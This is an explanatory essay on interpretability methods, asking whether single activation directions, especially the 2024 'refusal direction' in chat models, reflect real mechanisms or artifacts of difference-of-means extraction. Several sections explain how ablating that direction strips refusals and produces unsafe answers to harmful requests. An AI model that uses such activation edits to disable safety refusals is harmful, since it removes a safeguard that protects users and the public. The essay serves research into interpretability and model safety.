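# Are one-dimensional explanations of model behavior discoveries or artifacts of the method?

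## Directions in a model's activations, and the 2024 finding about refusal

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms these lists step by step, and uses the last of them to compute how probable each possible next word is. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behavior by examining the numbers in between. Since 2022, it has become common for them to choose a behavior or concept, such as refusing a request or treating a statement as true, and report that a single direction in the space of these numbers governs it, meaning that the position of the model's internal state along that direction predicts, and to some degree determines, what the model does.

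The best-known case is refusal. Companies train chat models to decline harmful requests, and Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that in each of 13 chat models, one direction controlled whether the model declined. This result reduces thousands of numbers to one. It may describe the model correctly, but the usual procedure for finding a direction returns exactly one however the model works, so part of the simplicity may come from the procedure. Psychologists have had a similar dispute for more than a century over whether the general factor of intelligence, a single quantity that statistical analysis extracts from scores on many tests, exists in people's minds or only in the analysis.

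### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. At any depth, a token's vector is therefore its original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream.

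Two components in each layer add to the stream in turn. Attention moves information between token positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at one position at a time. If $x_i^{(l)}$ stands for the residual stream at token position $i$ and the start of layer $l$, a layer amounts to

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

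After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

The vector $x_i^{(l)}$ is an activation, the list of numbers the model computes at one layer and one token position while it processes a text. Its length, the dimension of the residual stream, ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. A 50-token prompt passing through 32 layers produces 1,600 such activations.

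Elhage and colleagues point out that, because the structure is additive, one could rotate the whole space and every matrix connected to it in the same way without changing the model's behavior. There is therefore little reason to expect a single coordinate, such as the 512th number in an activation, to mean anything on its own. Researchers instead look for directions, which usually involve all the coordinates.

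### Projections and angles

A direction is a vector of length 1 in activation space. To find how far an activation $x$ extends along a direction $\hat{r}$, one multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and sums the products:

$$\hat{r}^\top x = \hat{r}_1 x_1 + \hat{r}_2 x_2 + \dots + \hat{r}_d x_d.$$

This number is the projection of $x$ on $\hat{r}$. For example, in two dimensions, the activation $(2, 1)$ has a projection of $0.6 \cdot 2 + 0.8 \cdot 1 = 2$ on the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and a projection of 1 on the perpendicular direction $(0.8, -0.6)$. Multiplying each direction by its projection and adding the results gives back the activation, since $2 \cdot (0.6, 0.8) + 1 \cdot (0.8, -0.6) = (2, 1)$. In the same way, an activation with 4,096 coordinates splits into one component along any chosen direction and a remainder in the other 4,095 dimensions. In its strongest form,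 a one-dimensional explanation of a behavior is the claim that the remainder makes no difference to that behavior.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and -1 for opposite ones. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so chance alone would produce a value near 0.

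Both measures require a way to measure angles, but training does not determine one. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) showed why for a model's last layer in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. The final activation affects the output only through its dot products with a set of vectors, one for each possible next token. If the activation space is transformed by an invertible matrix and the token vectors are transformed to compensate, every output probability stays the same, but the angles between directions can change. Most studies, including the refusal study, follow the practical convention of using ordinary angles in the coordinates the model runs in.

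### The hypothesis that concepts are directions

The idea that such directions carry meaning goes back to word embeddings. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between those for "man" and "woman", as if one fixed gender vector separated each pair. The pattern was less general than the famous examples suggested. GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a later, larger one.

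Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, made the idea popular for the inner layers of neural networks. They call a representation linear if each feature $f_i$, meaning some property of the input, has its own direction $W_i$, and the activation is the sum

$$x_{f_1} W_{f_1} + x_{f_2} W_{f_2} + \dots$$

in which $x_{f_i}$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present. Their argument for expecting this rests on how networks work: linear functions make up most of the computation, and a later layer can recover a linearly stored feature with a weighted sum. The number of features need not stop at the number of dimensions. A high-dimensional space has room for a great many directions that are almost perpendicular, and a network can use them all at the price of some interference between features. The 2022 paper demonstrated this arrangement, called superposition, in small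 artificial networks.

The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" then spread quickly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers that used it in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The survey also found that researchers use the phrase for both a strong claim, that every feature a network uses corresponds to a direction, and a weaker one, that some features do.

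The strong version has clear counterexamples. Joshua Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. A circle needs two dimensions, and it keeps every day next to both of its neighbors, which a straight line cannot do. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to work out, for example, which day comes a given number of days after another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for language models, but says there is abundant evidence that directions approximate some human-interpretable features well over a useful range.

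Lee and colleagues object that the weak version, by contrast, is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a failed case was not one of the "some". They propose that a claim about linear representation should name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. A network trained on moves in the board game Othello shows how much the choice of feature matters. Classifiers that tried to recover from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers instead asked whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. Whether the same network appeared to represent the board linearly therefore depended on how the researchers described the board.

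The claim about refusal is reasonably good by this standard. It concerns one behavior in specific models, at specific layers and token positions, on a stated set of prompts, and a test could have refuted it.

### How researchers find a direction and intervene on it

To find a direction, researchers usually start with a contrast set, two groups of prompts that differ in the behavior or concept under study. One way to use the set is to train a linear probe, a classifier that predicts which group an activation came from using a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. The weights form a vector, so the trained probe defines a direction.

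The simpler way is to subtract averages. With $\mu^{(l)}_i$ for the mean activation on one group of prompts at layer $l$ and token position $i$, and $\nu^{(l)}_i$ for the mean on the other,

$$r^{(l)}_i = \mu^{(l)}_i - \nu^{(l)}_i .$$

This vector is the difference of means. Its direction shows the line along which the two averages differ, and its length shows how far apart they are. Dividing the vector by its length gives the unit vector $\hat{r}$. The subtraction yields only one vector, no matter how many ways the groups differ.

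A fitted classifier may not find a better direction than a simple difference of means, for a reason Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain in *The Geometry of Truth*. Suppose a model stores truth along one direction and an unrelated property along another that is not quite perpendicular to it. Logistic regression, the standard way to fit a classifier, tilts its direction to cancel interference from the unrelated property. The tilt helps the classifier sort the examples, but its direction no longer matches the one along which truth varies. If the unrelated property is equally common in both groups, it cancels out of the difference of means. In Marks and Tegmark's tests with true and false statements on LLaMA-2 models, the two methods classified about equally well, but the difference of means found directions with more influence on the model's output.

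Two interventions test whether a direction has such influence. Steering adds a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model runs:

$$x' = x + \alpha r.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and a difference-of-means vector, this shifts an average activation from the second group onto the average of the first. Directional ablation removes the component along the direction and keeps the rest:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top x.$$

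In the two-dimensional example, ablating $(0.6, 0.8)$ from $(2, 1)$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, whose projection on the ablated direction is 0. Steering moves every activation by the same amount, while ablation moves each one by the size of its component along the direction, so an activation with almost no component there hardly changes.

In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 130 papers that identify a concept inside a model and then use it to steer the model. They write that the object extracted in the first step, often a single vector, "bakes in assumptions about the geometry" of the concept. Early steering methods assumed that this geometry was a straight line, and a researcher who extracts one vector per concept makes the same assumption before looking at any data.

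### The refusal study

Arditi and colleagues first looked for the detailed circuit of neurons and attention components that produces refusals, but made little progress. They then tried a coarser hypothesis, described in their 2024 post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, which previewed the paper. They proposed that many different harmful instructions lead to the same intermediate feature in the residual stream, and that the model refuses once this feature is present. If so, erasing the feature should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and injecting it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

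The 13 chat models came from five openly available families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3. The smallest had 1.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the largest had 72 billion. For each model, the researchers used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions as a training set, and another 32 of each for validation. The harmful instructions came from collections that other researchers had built to test safety training, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a general set of instructions.

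They computed a difference of means at every layer and at each token position after the end of the instruction. These positions hold the fixed markers that close the user's turn and open the model's, so the tokens there are the same for every prompt, and the model has processed the whole request by the time it reaches them. This gives one candidate vector for each combination of layer and position. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and at least five such positions, so it has at least 160 candidates.

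The researchers chose one vector per model from this pool, based on its effects. Each model tends to open its refusals with the same few tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot", so the probability $P$ that it gives to those tokens at the start of its answer approximates the probability of a refusal. The researchers used the log-odds, $\log \frac{P}{1-P}$, as a quick score. They picked the vector whose ablation lowered this score most on the harmful validation prompts, subject to three conditions. Adding the vector had to raise the average score on harmless prompts above zero, which corresponds to a refusal probability above one half. Ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. The vector also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a direction near the end of the network might simply represent the word "I", and removing it would block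 the word without affecting whatever led to the refusal.

The selected directions came from different depths, ranging from layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B to layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. Their effect also varied, much more for inducing refusal than for preventing it. On the validation prompts, ablation lowered the average score to the equivalent of a refusal probability below 2% in every model. Addition raised it to the equivalent of more than 99% in Gemma 7B, about 75% in Qwen 7B and only about 53% in Llama-3 70B, which barely met the condition.

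The main tests used new prompts. In the first, the researchers ablated the selected direction at every layer and token position and gave each model 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public set covering ten categories of harm. They graded the answers in two ways. For the refusal score, an answer counts as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a fixed list, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The safety score comes from Llama Guard 2, a separate model that classifies an answer as safe or unsafe. The scores can disagree because an answer with no refusal phrase may still be harmless, and one that opens with an apology may go on to give the harmful content.

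The models refused nearly all the harmful requests without intervention, but ablating the direction lowered refusal rates and led to unsafe answers. In Llama-3 8B the refusal score dropped from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. Some answers therefore contained no refusal phrase but were still judged safe by Llama Guard, so the refusal score alone would have overstated how readily the model complied. The Llama model could still repeat a refusal sentence on request with the direction ablated, which shows that the intervention did not merely block stock phrases.

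For the second test, the researchers gave the models 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca and added the vector at all token positions, but only at the layer it came from. The models now refused requests they would normally have answered. The researchers called this result "unsurprising" because earlier work had already raised refusal rates by adding a direction, in one case by 8 percentage points. Preventing refusal in open-ended text was newer. Nina Panickssery, a co-author of the refusal paper, had earlier led work that extracted a refusal vector from contrasting multiple-choice answers. That vector changed which option a model chose but had little effect on its open-ended replies, so how well a "refusal direction" works depends on the contrasting examples used to extract it.

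In Llama-3 8B, subtracting the vector lowered the refusal score as far as ablating the direction did, to 0.01. But the model's loss on its own ordinary text (a measure of how badly it predicts that text) rose from 0.195 to 0.441 under subtraction, compared with 0.213 under ablation. Arditi and colleagues' explanation is that subtraction pushes the activations of harmless prompts, which already had little component along the direction, into regions the model does not normally use.

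### Side effects and stated limits

If the direction encoded only refusal, removing it should not affect the model's other abilities. This mostly held on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, where scores fell by less than 1% on average and most changes were indistinguishable from noise. The main exception was Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Yi 34B also scored slightly lower on two other tests.

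The results differed on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt people into common falsehoods. All 13 models scored lower with the direction removed, by between 1.0 points (Llama-2 70B) and 5.9 points (Yi 6B), which is hard to attribute to chance. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's categories, which include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, are close to the topics models refuse to discuss. They cite a study in which further training to undo safety training also lowered TruthfulQA scores. Their explanation is plausible, but it is equally possible that the direction represents something broader than refusal, such as whether a request contains a dubious claim, and that the model uses this both to correct falsehoods and to decline requests. The benchmark results do not distinguish between these explanations.

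The researchers acknowledge that they know little about what the direction means. They use "refusal direction" as a functional label and write that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing a person would recognize. Their contrast set could not have settled this, because it compares harmful requests, which the models refused, with harmless ones, which they answered, so harm and refusal vary together.

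They list other limits too. The results may not carry over to larger, proprietary or later models. Each of their measures of a model's coherence is flawed in some way. Their method of extracting the direction relies on heuristics and is probably not the best available. They describe the paper as "more of an existence proof that such a direction exists" than a careful study of how to find one. An existence proof shows that there is at least one such direction, though the phrase "single direction" in the title could be read as claiming that there is only one.

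### Readable, controllable, complete

Three claims about a direction are easy to confuse. A behavior is readable from a direction if the activations' projection onto it predicts the behavior. The behavior is controllable along the direction if changing that projection changes the behavior. The direction is complete if the behavior depends on nothing else in the activations.

The literature already separates the first two. Park and colleagues distinguish measuring a concept with a probe from changing it by adding a vector. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it. A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but showing that later layers use it requires an intervention. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) states that probing alone gives an upper bound on the information a model could use. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*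 (2026) sets out a similar scale for models that control robots, from features that can be decoded to features that can be steered.

In practice, a direction that a probe can read may have little effect on the model's output. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that a readable representation may be a by-product with no connection to the output. In a study of errors by medical language models, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a probe's confidence on a given case did not correlate with the effect of steering on that case ($r = -0.002$). *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) traces part of the problem to the probes, which pick up predictive patterns along directions with little effect on later computation. Confining probes to the directions with the most downstream effect lowered median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4% and substantially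 improved steering.

There is strong evidence that refusal can be read from a single direction in a model's activations, but that direction may track harmfulness instead. In a 2024 post, Arditi and colleagues report that the first principal component of the activations, the line along which they vary most, separates harmful from harmless prompts by itself, and that from a certain layer onward it coincides with the difference of means. They take this as strong evidence that refusal is one-dimensional, but the component separates prompts by harmfulness, not by whether the model refuses. They also examined four base models, which have had no chat training, and found that harmful prompts align with the refusal direction there too, much as they do in the chat models. By their account, base models do not refuse harmful requests, so in those models the direction tracks harm, or something close to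 it, without producing refusal. Chat training seems to have attached refusal to a distinction the model already made.

The evidence for controllability comes from two interventions, from which the paper concludes that the direction is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". Ablating the direction largely eliminates refusals, which supports necessity, and adding it induces them, which supports sufficiency. Both results hold for the prompts and models tested, and they are not explained by how the direction was selected, because the test prompts did not overlap with those used to choose it. Together they make a good case that changing activations along a single direction can both suppress and induce refusal. The evidence for sufficiency is less consistent, as the narrow margin in Llama-3 70B suggests.

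A direction can pass the paper's tests for being necessary and sufficient for refusal without being the only direction that produces it. For example, a model might refuse whenever the sum of two perpendicular components, $a$ and $b$, exceeds 1. Harmful prompts give each component the value 0.8, for a sum of 1.6, so the model refuses. Harmless prompts give each 0.1, so it answers. Ablating $a$ on a harmful prompt leaves 0.8, and refusal stops. Adding 1 to $a$ on a harmless prompt gives a sum of 1.2, and refusal starts. By these tests $a$ is necessary and sufficient, but $b$ contributes as much and would pass them too. The paper's ablation results therefore leave open a second direction that contributes to refusal alongside the first, although they do rule out, at least for the prompts tested, a backup mechanism that produces refusals on its own when the main one fails.

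Other measurements in the paper are more direct evidence that the single direction doesn't fully explain refusal. After removing the direction from the models' activations, the researchers gave them 159 harmful requests from another benchmark, HarmBench, and used a classifier to judge how often they complied. Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of the requests without a system prompt, but with only 22.6% under its default system prompt, which tells it among other things to avoid harmful content. In Llama-2 70B the rate fell from 62.9% to 4.4%. The Qwen models' rates hardly changed with their own, much shorter system prompt, or with Llama's in the two models the researchers tested with it. The counts do not show how many of the remaining answers were outright refusals and how many were evasive or useless. Still, something other than the component along the refusal direction kept the Llama-2 models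 from complying with most requests when the system prompt was present, because the intervention had removed that component everywhere. Later searches designed to look for more than one direction found several.

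## Why comparing two groups of prompts always yields one direction

Arditi and colleagues could not have found two refusal directions at the same layer and token position, because they obtained each candidate by subtracting the average activation on one group of prompts from the average on another. Each average is a point in activation space, and the difference between two points is a single vector. This is true whether the model refuses through one mechanism, ten, or something that no direction describes, and it would be true even in a network with random weights. They had many candidates, but each came from a different combination of layer and token position.

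### How many directions a set of groups can give

The general rule comes from discriminant analysis, a method for separating groups that the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936. Take $K$ groups of prompts, with $n_k$ prompts and an average activation $\mu_k$ in group $k$, and let $\mu$ be the average over all the prompts. The between-group scatter matrix records how the group averages spread around the overall one:

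$$S_B = \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k (\mu_k - \mu)(\mu_k - \mu)^\top .$$

The rank of this matrix is the number of independent directions along which the averages differ. Because $\mu$ is the overall average, the weighted deviations $n_k(\mu_k - \mu)$ sum to zero, so any $K-1$ of them determine the last. The rank is therefore at most $K-1$. For two groups with difference of means $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_2$, the matrix reduces to

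$$S_B = \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1 + n_2}\, \delta \delta^\top ,$$

which has rank 1 whenever the averages differ at all.

The averages of two groups of prompts always lie on a line, so comparing them yields one direction regardless of the data. With three groups, the averages can form a triangle, which takes two dimensions, or fall on a line, which takes one. A researcher who found three averages on a line would have learned something, because the data could have come out otherwise.

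### An example with two kinds of refusal

The single vector can hide the fact that a model has more than one kind of refusal. Suppose a model has two, type A and type B, and each shifts the activations along its own axis. Harmless prompts have an average activation of $(0,0,0)$, prompts that trigger type A refusals average $(4,0,0)$, and prompts that trigger type B refusals average $(0,4,0)$. A researcher who doesn't know about the two types puts all the refused prompts into one group.

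If the group contains equal numbers of each type, its average is $(2,2,0)$. The harmless average is zero, so this is also the difference of means. It points halfway between the two axes and has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. Ablating this direction from the average type A activation subtracts $(2,2,0)$ and leaves $(2,-2,0)$. This halves the squared length of the shift, from 16 to 8, and the same is true for type B.

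If nine in ten refused prompts are type A, the difference of means becomes $(3.6, 0.4, 0)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the type A axis and 0.11 with the type B axis.

| Mix of A and B | Difference of means | Cosine with A | Cosine with B | Squared shift left in A | Squared shift left in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | (2, 2, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 50% | 50% |
| 75/25 | (3, 1, 0) | 0.95 | 0.32 | 10% | 90% |
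| 90/10 | (3.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.99 | 0.11 | 1% | 99% |

The model is the same in every row, so only the choice of prompts changes the direction. A test set with the same mix of prompts would not reveal the problem. Ablating the 90/10 direction barely affects type B refusals, but they make up only a tenth of the test prompts, so the refusal rate could still fall by 90%.

The 50/50 direction might pass the tests for necessity and sufficiency even if the model has two separate triggers for refusal. Suppose the model refuses whenever either of the first two coordinates exceeds 3. After ablation, neither type has a coordinate above 2, so both kinds of refusal stop. Adding twice the difference of means to a harmless prompt gives $(4,4,0)$, so the model refuses.

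In the 2024 study, any kind of refusal missing from the harmful training prompts did not contribute to the average. With only 128 prompts per group, sampling noise also shifted the measured direction somewhat.

### Filters and patterns

A linear probe trained on the same two groups also gives one direction, but usually a different one. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, explain the difference with two terms that Haufe and colleagues introduced in neuroimaging in 2014. The pattern is the direction in which the activations move when the concept changes. The filter is the weighting of coordinates that best predicts the concept from the activations. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary along each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together, then

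$$\text{pattern} \propto \delta, \qquad \text{filter} \propto \Sigma^{-1}\delta .$$

The difference of means is the pattern, and a probe fitted by least squares is the filter. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) proves that no classifier ranks the examples better than this filter when both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance.

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ reduces the weight on directions along which the activations vary for other reasons. This reweighting is the general form of the tilt that Marks and Tegmark described for logistic regression. In the 90/10 example, suppose that activations also scatter around their type's average with a variance of 1 in every direction, and that the refused and harmless groups are equally large. The refused prompts then vary most along the line from A to B, so the filter gives that line less weight. The filter direction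 is about $(0.89, 0.45, 0)$, while the pattern is about $(0.99, 0.11, 0)$. The same activations thus give two different "refusal directions", and the probe's direction is much closer to the rarer type than the pattern is.

Fel and colleagues argue that one should use the filter to detect a concept and the pattern to change or erase it. If a change in the concept moves the activations along $\delta$, a later computation is unaffected only if it ignores $\delta$, and ignoring the filter direction is not enough. Likewise, projecting out the filter disables one detector but leaves a correlation with the concept that another linear detector can pick up. Projecting out the pattern removes all such correlation.

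They also show that the least-squares probe and the difference of means belong to one family of methods, which differ in how much weight they give to variance. The probe maximizes the squared correlation between the projection and the concept, while the difference of means maximizes that squared correlation multiplied by the variance of the activations along the direction. As the weight on variance grows further, the direction approaches the first principal component, the line of greatest variance, which doesn't depend on the concept labels.

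Fel and colleagues compared directions along this range using image classifiers trained to tell land birds from water birds. In every training image the background matched the bird, so a classifier could succeed using only the background. They estimated a direction for the background, penalized the classifier for relying on it, and measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background the classifier handled worst. At the probe end of the range, accuracy was about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. It rose quickly as the direction moved toward the difference of means, leveled off there and slightly beyond, and fell as the direction turned toward the principal component. The choice of estimator therefore affects accuracy, but every estimator in the family returns a single vector.

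In language models, the estimators can disagree almost completely. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied conflicts between a developer's system prompt and the user's message, such as when the system prompt asks for JSON, a data format, and the user asks for plain prose. It used Llama-3.1 8B's activations at the last token of the prompt to predict which instruction the model would follow. At its best layer, the difference of means was right 81% of the time (averaged over the two outcomes), logistic regression 92%, and the difference of means multiplied by the inverse covariance 97%.

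Averaged over layers, the absolute cosine similarity between the plain and the covariance-corrected difference of means was 0.022. Two random directions in this model's 4,096-dimensional activation space would typically have a similarity of about 0.012. The similarity was 0.069 between the plain difference of means and the logistic-regression direction, and only 0.296 between the two better predictors, the covariance-corrected and logistic-regression directions. The three pairs ranked in the same order in Qwen2.5 7B and gpt-oss-20b.

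The best predictor, the covariance-corrected direction, controlled the model poorly. On a subset of four conflicts, steering along it raised the share of coherent answers that followed the system prompt only from 13.2% to 15.6%. Steering along the average of four probes, each trained on one conflict, raised the share to 53.0%. These results agree with the warning against steering along a filter, but the more successful direction was itself an average of filters, and the researchers did not report steering with the plain difference of means.

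### Whether matching a full probe shows one-dimensionality

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) proposes a way to get evidence of one-dimensionality from two groups of prompts. The study used Qwen3 0.6B's activations on 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions. The difference of means, at its best layer, classified 99.75% of held-out prompts correctly. A logistic-regression probe using all 1,024 activation coordinates did exactly as well. Nabi reasons that if the model spread the distinction over several directions, the full probe would combine them and do better, so the tie is "evidence against such a multi-directional encoding".

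The comparison cannot support this conclusion, because a two-class linear probe is itself a single direction. It computes

$$w^\top x + b$$

and checks whether the result is positive. The activation $x$ affects the answer only through its projection on $w$, and nothing in the other 1,023 dimensions makes any difference. Nabi's results list the "full probe" and the "probe-weight direction" separately, with identical scores at the same layer, but apart from the choice of threshold these are the same classifier. The tie shows that two directions separate the groups equally well.

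A probe can combine several features, as Nabi says, and may then beat a badly chosen direction, but the combination is still one direction. In the 50/50 example, both kinds of refusal project to 2.83 on the difference of means, and harmless prompts project to 0. If individual activations scatter little, the difference of means and the probe both classify perfectly, even though the model has two kinds of refusal.

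The task was also easy. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached 96% accuracy, and when every method scores near 100%, a tie is weak evidence about any of them. Nabi reports that the two directions diverge in the middle layers, to a cosine similarity of about 0.73, while both still classify almost perfectly, and concludes that several distinct directions can do so. This undercuts the argument from the tie. Nabi does limit the claim to classification on these 400 examples. The claim is true within that limit, but it would be true of any two groups that a linear classifier can separate.

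A more informative comparison uses a nonlinear classifier, whose output can depend on more than one projection. In the 50/50 example, ablation leaves the two types at $(2,-2,0)$ and $(-2,2,0)$, with the harmless prompts between them at the origin. The refused and harmless groups now have the same average, so subtracting the averages again gives zero, and no flat boundary separates the groups. A nonlinear classifier can still separate them by their distance from the origin.

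Fel and colleagues found a real case of this in an image model. At one layer, they applied LEACE, which removes all linearly readable information about a concept, to the background in the bird images. A new linear probe fitted at that layer scored 0.59 on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a negative one, where 0.5 is chance. A nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. The model had continued to train with the erasure in place, which encouraged it to store the information in a nonlinear form, so the gap may be smaller in a model trained without the erasure.

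### What else differs between the groups

The difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the two groups, intended or not. In the refusal study, the vector could reflect average differences in topic, length or phrasing between the harmful and harmless prompts, as well as harmfulness.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, show how large such a component can be. They looked for six internal states, such as whether a model treats a prompt as a test, how capable it takes itself to be and how much is at stake. For each state they wrote 200 pairs of prompts that asked the same question with different opening sentences. For instance, one opening said that the answer would be scored, and its counterpart said that a friend was asking casually. This gave six differences of means for each of the five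 models, and the first principal component of the six accounted for 68% to 97% of their variance, depending on the model.

Li and colleagues interpret this component as a shared signal that "the prompt has been modified". If they are right, subtracting averages produced mostly the same vector for six supposedly different concepts. But this interpretation is uncertain, because both prompts in each of their example pairs have an added opening, so the effect of having one should largely cancel out. Principal component analysis also gives more weight to longer vectors, so one very long vector among the six could dominate the first component even if the others don't share its direction.

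The six probes that Li and colleagues trained on the same prompts pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, with cosine similarities of at most 0.25. They take this to confirm that the six states are independent. But the study of conflicting instructions found cosine similarities just as low between directions for the same distinction, so a low value is weak evidence that two directions represent different things. Each probe also came from the layer that suited its state best, which makes the angles between them harder to interpret.

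A confound can also make a direction look more predictive than it is. Balp-Straffon and colleagues checked for this by training a classifier only on surface facts about each prompt, without the model's activations. These facts were which pair of instructions conflicted, which of the two was in the system prompt, and which style of wording each side used. The classifier predicted the outcome with 80% accuracy, because the model followed some kinds of system instruction far more often than others. The best activation probe reached 97%, which should be compared with this 80% rather than with the 50% expected from random guessing. The 17-point difference is good evidence that the activations contain more than these surface facts. The plain difference of means reached 81%, only one point above the classifier.

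Their tests on different kinds of instruction suggest that even the better direction was partly a mixture. In Qwen2.5 7B, the covariance-corrected method reached 95% accuracy on all conflicts pooled together. Its accuracy averaged 68% when it was trained and tested on the same category of instruction, and 50%, which is chance, when it was trained on one category and tested on another. Much of the pooled accuracy may have come from telling categories apart, although each category had less training data, which could explain some of the drop.

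A related problem is that when a contrast set spells out the difference between the groups, a near-perfect score on it is weak evidence of how a direction will perform on ordinary text. Hai and Li tested probes for social attributes such as gender in six models. AUROC was close to 1.0 on pairs like "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", but fell to between 0.55 and 0.75 on more realistic text, in which most sentences mention no such attribute. By their formula, if only 30% of the texts contain a marker of the attribute, even a perfect detector of markers cannot exceed an AUROC of about 0.755.

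### The case for the difference of means

Despite these problems, researchers who need one direction have good reason to use the difference of means, $\delta$. Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI argues that it is "worst-case optimal" for editing a concept with two values. The worst case matters because researchers don't know which weighted sum of coordinates the later layers use. Adding $\delta$ to the activations increases every weighted sum $w$ that is higher on average when the concept is present, because $w^\top\delta > 0$ for all such sums. If a vector $u$ points in any other direction, at least one $w$ has $w^\top\delta > 0$ but $w^\top u < 0$, so adding $u$ would decrease that sum.

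A second post from EleutherAI states a similar result for erasing a concept. Neutralizing the difference of means is necessary and sufficient to remove all linearly readable information about a two-valued concept. This justifies directional ablation better than convenience does. But the result covers only the layer and the kind of prompts used to compute the averages, while Arditi and colleagues removed one vector at every layer and token position.

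In the 90/10 example, adding the difference of means raises the type B coordinate by only 0.4, compared with 3.6 for type A. This is consistent with the argument, which guarantees the sign of the change but not its size. The argument also assumes a concept with two values, so it identifies the best single direction without showing that a single direction is enough.

Most of the empirical evidence comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of methods for detecting and steering concepts. They tested 500 concepts, with 144 training examples per concept, at two layers in each of two models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B. For detection, the difference of means had the highest average AUROC, 0.942, followed by a linear probe at 0.940 and their own new method at 0.938. The differences among the three were not statistically significant. Sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large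 dictionary of directions without labels, scored 0.695.

For steering, another language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance and presence of the concept. Although the two methods detected concepts equally well, the difference of means scored 0.239 and the linear probe only 0.098, a difference that the distinction between patterns and filters predicts. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked far better than either, scoring 0.894.

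The benchmark favors the difference of means over other ways of choosing one direction. It does not test whether one direction is enough, because the steering-vector and probe methods that Wu and colleagues compared each learn a single direction per concept. Many of the concepts were also easy to recognize from their vocabulary, and a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

### Procedures that can return several directions

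In iterative null-space projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, a researcher trains a linear classifier, projects its direction out of the activations, and repeats this on what remains until no classifier beats chance. This can produce many directions, but the number of rounds is not a count of the model's mechanisms. Each round removes a filter, and by Fel and colleagues' argument this usually leaves a correlation that the next classifier can find, even when the concept shifts activations along only one line. Removing the difference of means instead would end the procedure after one round, even in the example with two kinds of refusal. The procedure also removes only information that a linear classifier can find, and in the bird experiment it too left a background signal that a nonlinear probe could detect.

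Another approach keeps the individual differences instead of averaging them. A researcher matches each refused prompt with a harmless counterpart, subtracts the activations within each pair, and stacks the results in a matrix. The singular vectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the total squared difference each one accounts for. In the 90/10 example, with no other variation, the first vector lies along the type A axis and accounts for 90% of the total, and the second lies along the type B axis and accounts for 10%. In the 50/50 example the two shares are equal, and any pair of perpendicular directions in the same plane fits equally well, so the method finds the plane but can't identify the type A and type B axes within it.

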